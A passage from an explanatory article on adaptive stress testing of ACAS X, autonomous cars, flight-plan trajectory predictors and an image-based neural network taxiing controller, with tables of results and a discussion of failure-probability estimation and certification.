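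- **Category 3:** The sharp manoeuvre came earlier and brought the aircraft to the same altitude, with advisories active for most of the encounter.
- **Category 4:** The aircraft were at about the same altitude with no active advisory early on, and one later moved fast against its advisory.

In the other two categories, the pilots' intended vertical speeds stayed closer together:

- **Category 5:** The aircraft crossed in altitude and seemed to be separating, so ACAS X issued no advisory. They then turned back towards each other.
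- **Category 6:** The aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilot had responded, so obeying it brought them closer.

These groups help a designer because they call for different responses. Lee and colleagues thought that no reasonable system could prevent the Category 1 collisions, since the pilot takes five seconds to respond. They also thought that pilots rarely fly like that. Category 5 comes from a deliberate choice to avoid unnecessary alarms. Category 6 is the same kind of bad timing that the team described in the 2020 article.

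Experts still had to interpret the results. The rules for Category 6 were that the intended vertical speeds always differed by less than 50 feet per second, the second pilot was responding to an advisory at some point, the first aircraft received an advisory to cross the other's altitude at some point, and the measured altitude difference was at or below 50 feet for no more than 21 seconds. The rules included neither a crossing during the pilot's delay nor the order of events. Lee and colleagues learned both by examining the encounters.

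The six categories also leave out some failures. The GBDT missed about 16% of NMACs in testing. If the tree behind the categories had a similar miss rate, roughly one NMAC in six was in a leaf where most encounters were safe, so no category explained it.

### Patterns and causes

The rules describe patterns in simulated data and do not establish what caused a collision. A rule may identify a cause of failure, a consequence of it, or something that tends to accompany it. An active advisory, for example, is likely to be common among NMACs because ACAS X issues advisories when aircraft are already in danger. The patterns also depend on which failures the search found. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, noted that the best failures AST finds from one starting point tend to be minor variations of each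 other. They considered automatic categories helpful for reading AST's results but "purely extrinsic", because the categories do not refer to the underlying model.

To test for a cause, a researcher has to change something and run the simulation again. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies a formal theory of causes to crashes of a simulated car driven by a neural network. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) removed obstacles from crash scenes and reran them. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 did. An equivalent test for Category 1 would replay each encounter without the sudden climb and check whether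 the aircraft still came too close.

Other researchers have continued to work on sorting failures. *Dynasto* (2026) uses temporal logic rules to detect events such as braking or cutting in, then groups driving failures by those events. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses records from deployed systems instead of simulated failures, and aims to produce the categories without human effort.

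### The AdaStress software

NASA's software engineering handbook lists AdaStress, an open-source package from Ames, as a tool for stress testing and explanation, and says that GBDTs provide the explanations. The package's documentation, NASA's *AdaStress*, does not mention GBDTs. It instead describes an experimental analysis intended to prove where the estimated risk of failure stays within a limit, and recommends the results only for "casual and nonrigorous analysis". The package's entry on a statistics site for the programming language Julia, also titled *AdaStress*, lists ten direct dependencies, none of which handles grammars or decision trees.

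The GBDT code is in a separate package, *GBDTs.jl*, which Kochenderfer's Stanford laboratory started in October 2017, according to Julia Packages. Lee and Kochenderfer also maintain *ExprRules.jl*, a package for writing grammars, according to JuliaHub.

To use AdaStress, engineers provide a simulator and functions that restart it, advance it, detect a failure and measure the distance to one. The package has two interfaces. With a black-box simulator, AdaStress supplies only a random seed at each step, as in the ACAS X tests. A gray-box simulator exposes its random variables and their probabilities, so AdaStress can directly choose, for example, a gust of wind. The simulator and the tester can also run as separate programs that exchange little information, so a company can have a system tested without revealing how it works.

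Monte Carlo tree search finds individual failures from a fixed starting point. AdaStress also includes two learning methods, Q-learning and soft actor-critic, that produce a general policy for causing failures from many starting points. NASA gives a rule of thumb for setting the reward for a failure. A disturbance five standard deviations from normal lowers the score by about 12.5 points, so 30 in a row lower it by 375. A reward of 375 would make even that very unlikely failure worth finding.

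According to the documentation, Lee proposed and developed AST during his PhD, under Kochenderfer's supervision, and later directed the creation of AdaStress. The documentation lists Kochenderfer's university as Stanford but does not name the university that awarded Lee's degree.

JuliaHub lists Rory Lipkis and Adrian Agogino as the contacts for AdaStress and gives its licence as the NASA Open Source Agreement, version 1.3. An undated registry entry, Ecosyste.ms' *AdaStress*, dates both the first and the latest release to "about 2 years ago".

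## Other aircraft software, cars and neural networks, 2018 onward

From 2018, Lee and his co-authors took AST beyond collision avoidance for airliners and tried it on self-driving cars, flight-planning software and a neural network that steers an aircraft from camera images. A 2022 paper extended it to collision avoidance for small drones. The cars, the flight-planning software and the neural network each posed a problem that had not come up in the ACAS X tests, and the researchers changed the search or the reward to deal with it.

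Lee was the first author of the main ACAS X papers. The papers on cars, flight plans and images each had a Stanford researcher as first author and Lee as second or third. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* cites his PhD dissertation, on AST and the categorisation of failures, as a 2019 Carnegie Mellon dissertation. The March 2020 paper on camera images lists him with KBR Inc. at the NASA Ames Research Park, so he may have worked at Ames through a contractor then.

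### A car at a pedestrian crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Mark Koren, Saud Alsaif, Lee and a fourth author tested a simulated car approaching a crossing on an otherwise empty road. They had presented the work at a conference in June 2018. Koren and Alsaif contributed equally.

Koren and colleagues controlled the car with a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their version treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so that the car would stop at the crossing, but it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. They knew this was unsafe, but their aim was to see whether AST could exploit bad driving, not to build a good driver.

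At each time step, the search chose each pedestrian's forward and sideways acceleration, along with four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The team compared MCTS with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose disturbances based on the current situation. The table gives the number of simulator steps each method used and the score of the collision it found. Scores closer to zero are better.

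| Scenario | MCTS steps, as published | MCTS steps, average run | Deep learning steps | MCTS score | Deep learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting nearer | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting farther away | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

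Koren and colleagues wrote that deep learning needed less than 1% of the steps that MCTS did. Their figures support this in two scenarios, but the share was 43% in the one with the more distant pedestrian. These percentages depend on multiplying the steps in an average MCTS run by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Compared with a single average run, deep learning took about a sixth as many steps with the nearer pedestrian and a sixteenth as many with two pedestrians, but about 43 times as many with the more distant one. This comparison is still uneven, because the MCTS figures count only the steps needed to find a collision, while the deep learning figures cover the training of the network.

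Deep learning found the higher-scoring collision every time. Part of its advantage came from sensor noise. MCTS could not set the noise to exactly zero, and many tiny errors added up over a long run. With the noise removed, the MCTS score for the nearer pedestrian improved from −131 to −71, close to the network's −62.

The search could score a less likely collision above a more likely one, because the reward at each step was $-\log(1+M)$ rather than the logarithm of the probability. Here $M$ is the disturbance's distance from average, in standard deviations. Suppose one sequence has two disturbances of one standard deviation each, and another has a single disturbance of two. Under the team's bell-curve model, the first sequence is about 2.7 times as likely. Yet its total reward is $-1.39$, compared with $-1.10$ for the second, so the search ranks it lower.

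The network also received the positions and velocities of the pedestrians relative to the car, while MCTS used only random seeds. Many simulators do not provide access to this information. Koren and Kochenderfer removed the requirement in 2019 by using a network with memory, whose inputs are the previous disturbance and the initial conditions.

### Unavoidable collisions and repeated ones

The search found a fault in the car only in the scenario with the more distant pedestrian, who stepped into the road too late for the car to react. Koren and colleagues suggested that the car should also watch for people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame and a designer would have had nothing to fix. The search returned these collisions because the team had defined any collision as a failure.

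In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) addressed both this problem and AST's tendency to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Kochenderfer was an author, but Lee was not.

To exclude unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that determines who is at fault. RSS calculates a minimum safe distance and blames a driver who does not respond properly after the distance becomes too short. For a car approaching something stationary, with no reaction delay, the minimum lengthwise distance is

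$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is the braking that the rules require. Corso and colleagues set $b$ to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 25 miles per hour, the distance is then about 9 metres.

The new RSS reward counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run. Corso and colleagues trained one search with the ordinary reward and another with the RSS reward, and drew 1,000 sequences from each. The car was blameless in most of the collisions from the first search, but in the second it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

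They dealt with repetition separately, by giving a bonus to failures whose paths differed from those already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures from the ordinary search involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, a pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but the lead car braked too little in 4 and the second car followed too closely in 6.

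These changes made the search more useful to designers. But when the search rewards variety, the failure with the highest score is not necessarily the most likely one, which the search was originally meant to find. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work, so the experiments do not show whether one search can find failures that are both varied and the car's fault.

### Flight plans that produce one answer at the end

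In 2019 Lee led a test of trajectory-planning software. The software had to fly a simulated aircraft to a target without entering keep-out zones while the search added sensor noise. Like the tests of ACAS X, this one could proceed step by step.

Robert Moss of Stanford, Lee and engineers from GE faced a different problem in 2020. They tested only the trajectory predictor, the part of the system that turns a flight plan into a detailed path. It takes the whole plan at once, so there is no result to reward until the last waypoint is in place. The team could have run it on partial plans, but that would have been too expensive. Instead, they changed the search:

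1. The search builds a plan by choosing 12 waypoints in turn. A random seed sets each waypoint's direction and distance from the last one, and the wind there.
2. It runs the predictor once, on the finished plan.
3. It calculates a reward from the result and uses it to update the values of the earlier choices.

Halfway through the random part of each run, the search also reused the best seed it had found so far, which helped it find failures sooner.

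The failures were inconsistencies in turns. The length of a circular arc equals its radius times the angle it covers. If the length given by the predictor differed from this by more than 10 feet, the run counted as a failure. The team replaced miss distance with

$$d = 100 \log\left(\frac{10}{\text{largest discrepancy in feet}}\right)$$

which is zero at the threshold and becomes more negative as the error grows. A run without a failure scored $\log p - d$, where $p$ is the probability of the plan. For a run with a failure, the team multiplied this amount by 100.

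The multiplication raises the scores of severe failures but can lower those of mild ones. For a plan with a log-likelihood of −200, a discrepancy of 3 nautical miles gives a $d$ of about −751 and a score of about 55,000. A discrepancy of 11 feet is also a failure, but it scores about −19,000. A harmless discrepancy of 9 feet scores −211, so the search would rank it above the 11-foot failure.

The team ran each method 5,000 times on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles:

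| Method | Failures | Run with first failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST with MCTS | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the random sampling towards the most promising runs. The ACAS X experiments had lacked this kind of comparison, so AST's large lead is useful evidence. However, the lead is in the number of failing runs, not distinct defects. Once AST found a failure, it kept returning to similar plans to find more likely versions of it. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which is possible in the team's model but unlikely.

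Other failures had waypoints that were merely close together, and only AST found some of these. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart and the predicted turn ran 3 nautical miles past its end. Moss and colleagues reported the failures to the developers and noted that judging the effect on a flight would require simulating the complete flight management system.

### A neural network that steers from images

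When a neural network works from images, every pixel can change, which creates too many combinations for the search to try. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) reduced each image disturbance to a single number.

The system they tested kept a simulated Cessna near the centre of a taxiway, using one picture per second from a camera on the right wing. A program shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a neural network turned these into a rudder command. The system performed well in 400 ordinary simulations, where the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a metre.

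At each step, AST chose only a limit on how much any pixel could change and whether to push the steering left or right. Marabou, a tool for mathematically checking neural networks, then calculated which pattern of changes within that limit would move the rudder command furthest in that direction. Drifting more than 10 metres from the centreline counted as a failure.

Limited to full pushes left or right, AST found no failure with changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range, but it found one at 2.8%. At 4%, pushing constantly in one direction took the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 seconds. At 3.5%, a constant push was not enough, so AST steered the aircraft right and then sharply left, taking it off the taxiway after 21 seconds. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random patterns per image, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

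They also compared MCTS with a deep learning method. MCTS took 1 to 6 hours and found likelier failures when it had two or four disturbances to choose from at each step. Deep learning took 24 to 36 hours, did better with six, and produced a policy that worked from any starting position.

The pictures suggested why the network failed. The disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes. Julian and colleagues tested this explanation by varying where the aircraft started along the taxiway. It reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and otherwise stayed on the taxiway. Because the researchers controlled the starting point, the result is evidence that crossing in a gap was a cause of the failure.

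Lee also worked on trust in neural networks in a 2020 paper that used nearest neighbours, the known examples most similar to a new input.

### Dependence on the disturbance model

AST finds the most likely failure according to a human-written model, which can be wrong. In the taxiing tests, the likelihood of a disturbance depended only on the largest change to any pixel, so a pattern optimised by Marabou counted as just as likely as random speckle of the same strength. Neither looks much like the skid marks and puddles on real taxiways, which Julian and colleagues proposed to study later. The pedestrians in the car tests were also unrealistic, because their random movements did not depend on where the car was.

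In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) acknowledged that AST "is not a silver bullet" because it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. They added that the search can settle on a local optimum and miss a more likely failure elsewhere.

A good model may sometimes be too difficult to build. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), Du and Driggs-Campbell tested a self-driving car on a simulated motorway, where the search controlled the eight nearest vehicles. Each vehicle could change lane in either direction, accelerate, brake or carry on, which allows 390,625 combinations at every step. Drivers also react to one another, so the probability of one vehicle's move depends on the others.

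Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced probability with human judgment. People labelled moments from simulated drives as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. The search received a reward for moments that the network rated as dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one of two starting situations, the car broke the RSS rules for a median of 32% of the time, compared with 21% in a search that used only that distance. Their search does not need a probability model, but it cannot identify the most likely failure.

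### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Lee was the fourth of five authors of a broad review of the field. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, covered software that controls physical machines, and divided safety validation into three tasks:

- **Falsification** is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
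- **Most-likely failure analysis** is the search for the failing sequence with the highest probability. This is the task that AST performs.
- **Failure probability estimation** measures how often the system fails, counting every way it can do so.

The probability of the most likely failure can be a poor guide to how often a system fails. Suppose one system can fail in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another can fail in 10,000 separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The second system's most likely failure is a thousand times less likely than the first's, but the second system fails once in 100 runs, ten times as often as the first. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argued that the most likely failure puts a bound on the likelihood of failures. If the search has found the most likely failure, its probability is an upper limit for each individual failure, but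 not for all failures combined.

To estimate the total when failures are rare, researchers often use importance sampling. They simulate an altered world in which dangerous disturbances are more common, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $p$ is the probability of a sequence in the original model, and $q$ is its probability in the altered model. The last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is ten times as likely in the altered model therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. The method needs many examples of failures to choose a good $q$, and a search like AST could supply them.

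The survey also compared search methods. General optimisation methods need only a safety score for each complete run, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the run's length. Path-planning methods reuse parts of earlier runs and can measure how much of the search space they have covered, but they work poorly with randomness they do not control. Reinforcement learning handles such randomness and long runs well, but may need many simulations and careful training.

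### Searches that find nothing, and certification

AST can miss failures, so unlike a mathematical proof, it cannot rule them out. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) examines another network for taxiing aircraft. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft always stayed on the runway. The paper treats these runs only as support for the network's safety, because they do not include every possible path, and goes on to formal verification.

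If a long series of random simulations produces no failures, researchers can calculate a statistical limit on the failure rate. They cannot do this from an equally long AST search, because AST chooses its disturbances instead of drawing them at their natural frequency. Corso and colleagues described other ways to decide when to stop testing, such as measuring how evenly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. This measure can reveal large untested areas but does not give the probability of a failure there.

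These limits affect what AST can contribute to the approval of aircraft software. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software* (Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues, 2021) considers how a manufacturer might use AST to produce evidence for certification. Joachim Hochwarth had worked on the trajectory predictor tests at GE, and Lee was the second of nine authors. The paper examines two approaches to certification: DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, and Overarching Properties, an alternative based on broader criteria.

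They argued for AST because components that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. Tests written from a list of requirements may miss such failures, while AST can search for them in the complete system under simulated operating conditions. They concluded that AST is useful for locating errors and appears to be compatible with both approaches.

Moss, Lee and their co-authors had proposed using AST during development in addition to requirements-based testing, so it does not replace the required tests. A failure that AST finds is direct evidence of a problem that the developers can fix. A manufacturer would still need other evidence, such as an estimate of the failure probability, to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.
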